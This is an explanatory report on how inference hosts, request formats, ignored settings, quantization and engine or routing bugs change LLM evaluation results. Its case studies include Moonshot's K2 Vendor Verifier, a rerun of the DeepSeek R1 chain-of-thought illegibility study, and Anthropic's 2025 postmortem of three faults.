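Each family of models has its own format for tool calls, and hosts have to reproduce it exactly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) warns that a host that converts requests to harmony incorrectly will at least get worse tool calls. Even official files can be wrong. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on Hugging Face, lists places where the template published with gpt-oss-120b departs from OpenAI's description of harmony, mostly around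 tool calling. Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the tool-call parser before it could use its own reference deployment of Meta's Muse Spark Open.

### Moonshot's test of other hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether a host's copy of Kimi K2 calls tools when the official API does, and whether those calls fit the schema, the formal description of a tool's arguments. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools that the model may not need. In a sample from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version of the test, a user chats about an AI-generated wallpaper. The model has tools to search the web and fetch a page, but the official API answers without calling either.

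The verifier counts the requests on which both services call a tool. Precision is that number divided by all the host's calls, and recall is that number divided by all the official API's calls. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared calls / (host's calls + official calls)

For example, the official API called a tool on 1,274 requests, and a copy of the model running on vLLM did so on 1,325. Both called a tool on 1,086 requests. The copy's precision was therefore 1,086/1,325, or 82.0%, and its recall was 1,086/1,274, or 85.2%. Its F1 was 2,172/2,599, or 83.6%.

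Even a perfect host would score below 100%, because sampling is random and some requests are borderline. When Moonshot ran its own API repeatedly, F1 averaged 84% for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot treats 80% and 73%, respectively, as the lowest acceptable scores. The table shows some of the results for the September version.

| Endpoint | Tool calls | F1 | Calls that fit the schema |
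|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | (standard) | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 80% or more | 96.7% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 80% or more | 72.5% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

An evaluator needs to measure both whether a provider's tool calls are valid and whether it calls tools in the same cases as the official API. All of Groq's calls were valid, but it often didn't call a tool when the official API did. Nebius's F1 score implies that it and the official API both called a tool in about 485 cases, which gives Nebius a precision of 75% and a recall of only 38%. An agent running on Nebius would often have answered without looking anything up.

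F1 can also make a bad endpoint look nearly acceptable. On Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. Its F1 was 68.1%, close to the 73% threshold. But an endpoint that called a tool on every request would have scored 65.7%, so Chutes barely distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't.

Neither measure checks whether the arguments make sense, so a search for the wrong museum would pass. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so it benefits if they do badly. It has published half of the requests, though, and EvalScope's version lets anyone run them. Moonshot has since added tests of other abilities to the verifier.

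### Why Kimi K2 failed on vLLM

The vLLM result in the table was measured after a series of repairs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes them. On the first attempt, with vLLM 0.11.0, the model made 248 tool calls, 218 of them valid. Through the official API, it had made 1,286, all valid.

To find the main cause, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant vLLM was building the prompt incorrectly. For security, vLLM passes a chat template only the settings that the model's code lists by name. Kimi's code did not list the setting that opens the model's turn, but accepted it through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM discarded it without an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. Moonshot fixed this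 by listing the setting by name.

Another fault appeared in conversations where the model had already called a tool without writing any text. vLLM converted the empty text of that earlier message into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it copied the list's code, including the brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

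The parser also discarded some good calls. Kimi K2's tool-call IDs should have the form `functions.search:2`, but some of the test conversations contained IDs without the prefix, such as `search:0`, which Moonshot's own API had generated. The model sometimes copied this format and wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser read the tool's name from the text after the full stop, so it discarded these calls because their IDs had no full stop. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old IDs before passing them to the model, and Moonshot advises other hosts to do the same.

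After Moonshot's fixes, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid according to the post's final table (its text gives 971). The share of valid calls fell from 88% to 76% because the broken deployment had made so few calls. An evaluator who looked only at that share would have preferred the broken deployment.

Some of the remaining invalid calls were to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. SGLang, another open-source engine, had a similar share of valid calls (73%), as did the four hosts at 72% to 73%, so those hosts were probably running a standard engine without an enforcer.

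Moonshot's own service thus scored 100% partly because of the software around the model. Evaluators should leave such software on to measure what customers get. To measure how reliably the model itself follows a schema, they should turn it off, which usually requires running the model on their own hardware.

Providers still differed in tool calling in 2026. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on Artificial Analysis's tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference deployment. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores to differences in how providers parse and format tool calls. Each score is based on 500 tasks, so the standard error of the gap is less than 3 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

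### Tools built into a provider's service

In the museum example, the evaluator supplies the search tool and the scaffold runs it. Some providers also offer built-in tools, which run on the provider's servers. With OpenAI's Responses API, for instance, the model can search the web and run code several times within a single request, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*.

The same model can have different built-in tools at different providers. The table shows which tools were available for Claude in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Features overview*.

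| Tool | Who runs it | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Provider | Yes | No | Yes | Beta |
| Code execution | Provider | Yes | No | No | Beta |
| Bash commands | Evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beta |

Amazon's cloud has a second Claude service, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs and which has both built-in tools. Readers of a report that specifies only "Claude on AWS" therefore can't tell which tools the model could have used.

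A score obtained with a provider's built-in tools may be impossible to reproduce at another host, even one with the same weights. The host may have no search tool, or its tool may use a different index and show the model less of each page. Its code tool may have different libraries or a shorter time limit. The original provider can also change its tools, so a rerun there may give a different score.

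An evaluator comparing models should usually supply the same tools to all of them, though a model may do better with tools like those its developer used in training. Built-in tools make more sense when the aim is to test the whole product. But they can conflict with privacy requirements. For example, Anthropic's code execution tool isn't available with zero data retention.

### Request formats and earlier reasoning

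Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so evaluators can test many models with the same code. Epoch AI warns that using this format can lower scores. It cites gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from OpenAI's newer Responses API and 23 percentage points on tau-bench from MiniMax's own interface. The developers' original statements show that much of the benefit comes from passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

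*Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI got the 3% gain by including earlier reasoning in requests, with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI's current guide describes the gain more broadly, as a benefit of using the Responses API instead of Chat Completions. Neither source specifies whether the gain is 3 percentage points or a 3% relative increase. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports a 5% gain for GPT-5 on tau-bench and attributes all of it to preserved reasoning.

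MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The 23-point gain is the largest of the five and comes from Tau², a successor to tau-bench. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about 11 of 500 problems, which could be chance in a single run. MiniMax doesn't give the number of runs, and it recommends its own API in the same article. But its version of the Chat Completions format can also carry the reasoning in an extra field, so evaluators can get the benefit without changing formats.

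Earlier reasoning helps because a model calls tools partway through a task. Suppose a model acting as a customer service agent works out that a traveller can get a refund only with insurance, then looks up the booking. If the scaffold returns the booking without the earlier reasoning, the model has to work out the rule again and may miss it. Tau² consists of tasks like this, which may be why the loss there was so large.

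How much of its earlier reasoning a model should be sent back depends on the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says the scaffold or host should keep gpt-oss's reasoning while the model is still calling tools and drop it after the final answer. OpenAI's Chat Completions specification has no field for this reasoning. Some hosts call the field `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`, so a scaffold that uses the wrong name may lose the reasoning without an error. *Reasoning Tokens*, from OpenRouter's documentation, says OpenRouter accepts either name.

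OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of its closed models. Its Responses API can store the reasoning between requests, or return an encrypted copy for the evaluator to send back. The encrypted copy works with zero data retention, so evaluators with private tests can also preserve reasoning. Preserving reasoning can also save money. In OpenAI's tests, switching from Chat Completions to Responses raised the share of input that was cached from 40% to 80%.

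### Settings that don't take effect

A provider that doesn't support a setting may reject the request, replace the value with the nearest one it supports, or ignore the setting. Client libraries do the same. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the Inspect manual, lists what happens to each level of reasoning effort at each provider. Some examples:

| Requested effort | Model and provider | Result |
|---|---|---|
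| None | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | The API returns an error |
| None | Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | The model reasons at its default effort, high |
| Low | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | The model runs at high effort |
| Low | Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral | The model runs at high effort |
| Max | gpt-oss-120b, Together AI | The model runs at high effort |

An evaluator who compared low and high effort on DeepSeek V4 Pro would find no real difference and might wrongly conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help. Comparisons that leave effort unset can also be unfair, because models have different defaults. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon default to medium effort, Claude Fable 5.1 to high, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to max.

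An aggregator can also change the reasoning effort. Some older models take a limit on reasoning tokens instead of an effort level, so OpenRouter converts the level into a share of the output limit: 20% for low, 50% for medium and 80% for high. Raising the output limit can therefore allow more additional reasoning than raising the effort level. For example, high effort allows 12,800 reasoning tokens when the output limit is 16,000, while medium effort allows 32,000 when the limit is 64,000.

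The reasoning effort setting can also fail to reach the provider, as happened between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b. The evaluator's log would still have recorded the requested effort. The number of reasoning tokens is better evidence of the effort actually applied, because it should normally rise with effort. Artificial Analysis found that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort.

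By default, OpenRouter considers only a few parameters when it chooses a provider, and reasoning effort, temperature and seeds are not among them. Evaluators who use those settings need its `require_parameters` option to limit requests to providers that officially support them. Even then, a provider can apply a setting incorrectly.

Some developers fix the temperature in their own API. Moonshot traced many of the odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, and its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model reasons, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The API also checks that the scaffold has returned the earlier reasoning. Other hosts of the same model may allow any temperature and skip this check, so they can miss mistakes that Moonshot's API would catch.

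GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, so evaluators can't set it to zero to reduce the variation between runs. They have to average more runs instead. A seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, can make runs more repeatable, but not every provider accepts one. Even with a seed, rounding differences on the provider's hardware can change the output.

GPT-6 Astra also doesn't return token probabilities. Some multiple-choice tests take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of asking the model to write one. An evaluator who used probabilities for an open-weight model and written answers for Astra would be comparing results from two different tests.

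## Quantization and faulty deployments at third-party hosts

Two hosts can give different answers to the same correct request with the same settings, because each chooses how precisely to store the model's numbers and which software to run. A precision label such as "FP8", which evaluators often look for when comparing hosts, is a weak guide to quality, because careful conversion to 8 or even 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, while a software fault can make an endpoint's answers unusable at any precision.

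### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each number with a nearby value from a coarser scale. Suppose a host stores weights in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 different values. It divides each weight x by a step size s and stores the nearest integer q. When the model runs, the software multiplies q by s to get an approximate weight:

q = round(x / s), approximate weight = s × q

The step has to be large enough for the biggest weight to fit. If the biggest weight in a group is 0.70, a step of 0.1 gives integers up to 7. If the group also contains a weight of 2.80, the step has to be 0.4, and the other weights lose precision:

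| Original weight | Approximate weight, step 0.1 | Approximate weight, step 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum: 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. If every input were 1, these four weights would contribute 0.53 before quantization and 0.50 or 0.40 afterwards. 4-bit methods usually give each group of 32 to 128 weights its own step size, to limit the rounding error caused by a single large weight.

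The table compares four common formats. BF16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, whose values are closer together near zero than among large numbers. INT4 spaces its 16 values evenly, as in the example.

| Format | Bits per weight | Next value above 1 | Memory for 100 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 1.008 | 200 GB |
| FP8 (most common version) | 8 | 1.125 | 100 GB |
| FP4 | About 4.25, with step sizes | 1.5 | 53 GB |
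| INT4 | About 4.5, with step sizes | Depends on the step | 56 GB |

Hosts can also quantize the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, and the key-value cache, which stores numbers for earlier tokens. Low-precision activations speed up the arithmetic, and a smaller cache leaves room for more conversations. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. The model scored 85.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500 in BF16 and stayed close to that with 4-bit weights. With weights, activations and cache all in 4 bits, it scored 66.4%. A label such as "FP4" doesn't specify whether it covers the weights, the activations or the cache.

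Some developers release their models in low precision, so a low-precision label doesn't by itself indicate a fault. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in MXFP4, a kind of FP4, and DeepSeek released R1 in FP8. Hugging Face explains that software without MXFP4 support unpacks the gpt-oss weights into BF16, which increases the memory gpt-oss-20b needs from 16 GB to about 48 GB. Unpacking cannot restore precision that the published weights never had, so a BF16 label on a gpt-oss endpoint doesn't indicate higher quality. Evaluators should therefore compare a host's label with the precision of the official weights, not with BF16.

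### Longer reasoning at the same accuracy

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 copies of three reasoning models with 4-bit and 3-bit copies in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. They quantized only the weights and set the temperature to 0. The table shows some of their results for two Qwen3 models, one with about 4 billion weights and one with about 30 billion. Round-to-nearest is the simple method described above, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding on the model's output.

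| Model | Format and method | Average score on six reasoning tests | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | BF16 | 72.5% | |
| Qwen3-4B | INT4, round-to-nearest | 61.2% | +43% |
| Qwen3-4B | INT4, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | INT3, AWQ | 45.7% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | BF16 | 74.8% | |
| Qwen3-30B | INT4, round-to-nearest | 75.6% | +43% |
| Qwen3-30B | INT4, GPTQ | 74.6% | +4% |
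| Qwen3-30B | INT3, AWQ | 68.4% | +33% |

Each test had only 30 to 100 questions, so gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. A clearer effect was that, with round-to-nearest quantization, the larger model wrote 43% more reasoning on average, though it was as accurate as before. Its reasoning on coding problems grew from about 15,000 tokens to 28,000. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would miss this change but would still pay for the extra tokens, and an output limit that was high enough before might cut off some answers.

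Copies with the same quantization label can also behave very differently. Lian and colleagues made several 3-bit GPTQ copies of Qwen3-4B that differed only in the sample text used to quantize them. The copy made with Wikipedia text averaged 28% and wrote about 30,000 tokens of reasoning per question, while the copy made with mathematical reasoning averaged 65% and wrote about 12,000.

Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. With round-to-nearest at 4 bits, Qwen3-4B solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 23, but lost only 3 points on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. The length of the reasoning probably explains much of the difference, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. If rounding sent the reasoning off course at one token in 10,000, it would affect about 1% of answers with 100 tokens, but 86% of answers with 20,000. The model can often recover, but this takes more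 tokens. Moonshot AI includes AIME in its tests of other hosts because long outputs expose quantization and cache faults that short benchmarks miss.

Lotfi and colleagues studied where quantized models make reasoning errors. They gave a BF16 model and its 3-bit copy the same text and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. The probabilities differed most where the BF16 model's prediction was already uncertain, often at words like "wait" and "alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning, and least for mathematical symbols. On MATH-500, the 3-bit copy gave 265 wrong answers, and in 139 of them it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The BF16 model did this in 19 of its 72 wrong answers. When the researchers made words like "wait" less likely, reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter on average and accuracy mostly held or improved, which supports the explanation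 that these words contribute to the errors.

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the larger ones lost less. The 14-billion-weight model in Lotfi and colleagues' study lost only 4 points on average in the 3-bit format that ruined the smallest one. Popular hosted models are several times larger, and hosts that quantize them usually list FP8 or FP4, not a 3-bit format. Such a model, if converted competently, therefore probably loses a point or two at most, much less than the worst endpoints in the Endpoint Accuracy Index lose.

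### DeepSeek R1 at two hosts with the same label

Safety researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This works only if the text is legible. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek R1's reasoning often lapsed into strings of unrelated words and fragments.

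Jose used OpenRouter to put 100 GPQA-Diamond questions to R1, three times each and without the answer options, and asked GPT-4o to score how illegible the reasoning was. Every request went to one host, Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that the host had affected the results, and ran the same code and questions on another host, Novita. Both hosts apparently served R1 in FP8.

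| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas Jose's paper reported that 29.4% scored above 7. Using Jose's published data, nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that percentage and got about 20% instead. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* also reported difficulty reproducing the R1 results.

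The accuracy figures help to show which host was at fault. Novita's copy of R1 gave fewer wrong answers, which would be odd if it were the worse copy. With about 300 responses from each host, the standard error of a gap between them is at most about 4 points, so the 11.5-point gap in incorrect answers is unlikely to be chance, though the 3.9-point gap in correct answers could be. An evaluator who compared only the shares of correct answers could reasonably have concluded that the hosts matched, even though one was producing gibberish.

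nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's reasoning had been least legible. Targon got 78% of them wrong and Novita 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It selects questions on which Targon's responses happened to be especially bad, so a second run at Targon would probably have looked better too.

Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" evidence that bad hosting had contaminated the results, and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had relied on OpenRouter's labels and avoided hosts marked as quantized. Jose wrote that it would have been better to run capability tests on several hosts to find out which one served R1 properly.

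The concession mainly affects the claim that R1's reasoning is often illegible. Jose thought the results for Qwen models were probably less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident. Jose also still saw some value in the evidence that models use illegible text. Such text could help a model more than no reasoning would, even if legible reasoning would help most, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun didn't test this. The rerun also doesn't affect findings about OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning nostalgebraist had found strange as well.

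Nobody has established what was wrong at Targon. The sampling settings may have been wrong, since Jose had noticed that low temperatures made R1's reasoning more legible, but an engine fault could produce similar text. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 on its own service, so there is no official endpoint to compare with.

### The same accuracy with different behaviour

A change in a model can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right while leaving the score almost the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changed answers flips. The paper compared 16-bit models with quantized copies on seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

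Although a model has more ways to be wrong than right, the gains and losses cancel out because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the originally incorrect answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the correct ones. If such a model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would lose 30 correct answers, and 53 of its wrong answers would change. If half of those became correct, 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong, but the score would fall by only 0.4 points.

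Dutta and colleagues also found that quantized copies wrote worse free-form text. On a test of two-turn conversations, GPT-4 gave the original Llama 2 70B 7.4 out of 10 and its quantized copies 6.8 to 7.2. In one example, the 4-bit copy didn't begin a story with the sentence given in the prompt. These are old models, the test has only 80 conversations, and the researchers chose the examples by hand. However, according to the literature review in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), later studies also found that answers changed even when accuracy stayed stable.

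Quantization can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri (2026) sorted 30,000 responses from five models into types of reasoning failure. Quantization lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, one type of failure, "shortcut collapse", rose from 44% to 78% of the wrong answers. A study of this model's mistakes would have reached different conclusions depending on whether it used the quantized copy.

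Refusals are especially important for safety evaluations. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of models and formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, with the largest drop in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B. The quality scores mostly measured similarity to reference texts, which is a weaker check than accuracy on a hard benchmark. The models had at most about 7 billion weights.

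Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested two copies of Llama 3.2 3B on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. The 16-bit copy complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Kadadekar had found the opposite for the same model, with two 4-bit copies refusing harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often. The two studies used different prompts and conversion methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that the number of bits isn't enough to predict whether a model will refuse more or less.

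Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect. On average, the shuffled errors had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in refusals. The effect therefore came from the exact pattern of rounding, which differs from one 4-bit copy to the next. If two hosts each make their own copy, the evaluator has to test refusals on both.

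Changed answers don't prove that a copy is worse. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without a clear effect on the overall rate of harmful answers. Some verdicts also change between two runs at the same endpoint whenever the temperature is above zero. An evaluator should therefore compare how often verdicts differ between two hosts with how often they differ between two runs at one host.

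Faulty deployments can distort studies of rare behaviour more than they distort capability tests. If a fault garbles 2% of responses, a benchmark score falls by at most 2 points. But if a study counts a strange behaviour that the model shows in 1% of its responses, and the graders mistake the garbled responses for that behaviour, the count triples. An endpoint can therefore match the reference on the Endpoint Accuracy Index and still be unsuitable for studying refusals, writing style or reasoning, which the index doesn't measure.

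### Engine bugs and wrong templates

Scores can differ even when the weights have the same precision. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six inference engines, using the same hardware, 16-bit weights, temperature 0 and prompts they had formatted themselves. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on the best engine and 61.9% on the worst, Ollama, which people mostly use on their own computers. The scores on the other five engines were within 5 points of one another.

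Pape and colleagues traced the differences to default settings that adjust token scores, and to optimisations that slightly change the arithmetic. Evaluators can correct a default once they know about it, but the arithmetic differences are harder to remove. Safety results were also affected, as the same R1 version's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

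Engines also have bugs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 from five engines and identified 28 root causes. The most troublesome for evaluators are silent errors, where the engine returns a plausible response with no warning. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied 70 such errors that developers had fixed in vLLM and SGLang:

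| Source of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine's general code | 30.6% |
| The code or configuration for a particular model, including chat templates | 25.5% |
| Low-level code for the hardware | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

Precision, the only one that hosts advertise, was thus the smallest category. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when it ran on vLLM. Given a word problem about a food order, the faulty version correctly worked out that the items cost $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. The cause was a mistake in how vLLM limited the range of earlier text that some layers could use, though a reader would probably have blamed the model. Developers took months to find the mistake.

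Wrong chat templates are equally hard to spot in the output. Suppose an evaluator uses a system message to tell a model never to reveal a password, but the host's template omits system messages. The model would give the password when asked, and the evaluator would record a failure to follow instructions. Testing the model with a few general knowledge questions and no system message would not expose the fault. The engine and the template can also each work well with other software and fail only when used together, as in the Kimi K2 case.

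### Faults soon after a release

These faults are most common when a model is new. A new architecture needs new code in each engine, and a new prompt format needs a new template and parser. Hosts that want to offer the model at release have little time to test these. Epoch AI's finding that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 worse than Qwen3 fits this explanation.

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented example. In OpenAI's guide for hosts, Kundel warned that getting the models to work as expected might take some time. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, similarly warned developers that performance and correctness could vary between providers, in a statement Durner quotes in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*. VentureBeat reported that when early users had mixed results, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that unstable hosting might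 be partly to blame. Azure's fault with reasoning effort also dates from this launch.

Some launch faults affect many hosts because they come from shared software. The host Fireworks AI found a serious bug in the code that converts gpt-oss's text into tokens and published a fix for everyone. It also concluded that the bug had lowered some of OpenAI's own published tool-calling scores. Fireworks AI was advertising its service and has an interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, a host could have matched OpenAI's published score and still had the bug.

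An evaluator who publishes a score in a model's first week should therefore treat it as provisional and repeat the test a few weeks later. Waiting doesn't guarantee a good endpoint, since some hosts still served gpt-oss-120b badly more than a year after its release.

### Cost-cutting or honest error?

Hosts have a motive to quantize models, because halving the precision of the weights halves the memory they need, and few customers would notice a small loss of quality. Artificial Analysis states that providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, but that sometimes they "simply ship bugs". Some hosts, such as CompactifAI, are open about trading away accuracy.

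However, most of the faults with a known cause were errors, including Azure's outdated copy of vLLM, the flaws in Kimi K2's own files and the wrong sampling settings for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Gemma 3 bug was in free software, whose developers gained nothing from it. A host that charges per token also has little financial reason to ignore a request for high reasoning effort, because it earns less when the model reasons less.

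Prices don't show whether cost-cutting caused most of the bad endpoints. These endpoints often aren't cheap, but a host could cut its costs and keep the savings instead of lowering its price.

The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because engineers publish explanations of bugs they have fixed, while a host that secretly uses cheaper weights has no reason to announce it. Outsiders can look for altered weights with statistical tests, but Epoch AI notes that these require a correct local copy of the model and details of the host's setup. The evidence therefore suggests that large losses are more often due to error than intent, but it doesn't show how often hosts accept small losses on purpose.

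Many cases probably combine deliberate cost-cutting with accidental changes to the model. A host may choose a faster engine setting or a 4-bit copy to cut costs, check that a benchmark score hasn't changed, and release it in good faith, unaware that the model's refusals or reasoning have changed.

If an error caused the bad endpoint, a report with a request that reproduces the fault may be enough to get it fixed, as it was at Azure. If the host chose a cheaper configuration on purpose, the evaluator will probably have to use another host.

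## Faults and silent changes in developers' own services

At the end of August 2025, an evaluator testing Claude Sonnet 4 would have received fewer faulty responses through Amazon Bedrock than from Anthropic, the model's developer. Three faults were affecting Anthropic's own API, and only one also affected Bedrock, on a much smaller scale. Evaluators often judge other hosts by comparing them with the developer's own API, so a fault there can both lower the model's score and make a correctly working host look faulty.

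### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, some short requests went to those servers, where the model gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting far more common. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly, or how much worse the answers were.

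The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later requests usually went there too. If 16% of requests had been misrouted independently, a 50-step agent task would have had about eight misrouted steps. With sticky routing, most tasks would have had none, and a minority would have run almost entirely on the wrong servers.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

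The third fault sometimes removed the most likely token from the model's choices. Anthropic first noticed this in December 2024 at temperature 0, where the model should always pick that token. Anthropic computed the probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, had converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4010 and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the most likely token is removed because its 16-bit value is too low.

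Anthropic added a workaround, then fixed the mismatch in August 2025 and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search should have made mistakes only among the least likely ones, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results, and only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

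| Fault | Models and dates | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix complete by 16 September, later on Bedrock | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | At most 0.18%, from 12 August | Under 0.0004%, from 27 August |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Share not published | Not affected | Not affected |
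| Wrong token selection | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Share not published | Not affected | Not affected |

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. It says these evaluations were too noisy to reveal the faults, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When the router misdirected 0.8% of requests, a benchmark score could have fallen by at most 0.8 points, even if every misdirected answer was wrong. That is less than the variation in a single run of GPQA-Diamond, which can easily be 2 points.

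Anthropic was also not running its quality tests continuously on the production system, where the routing error occurred. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would have passed. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the rise with that day's routing change.

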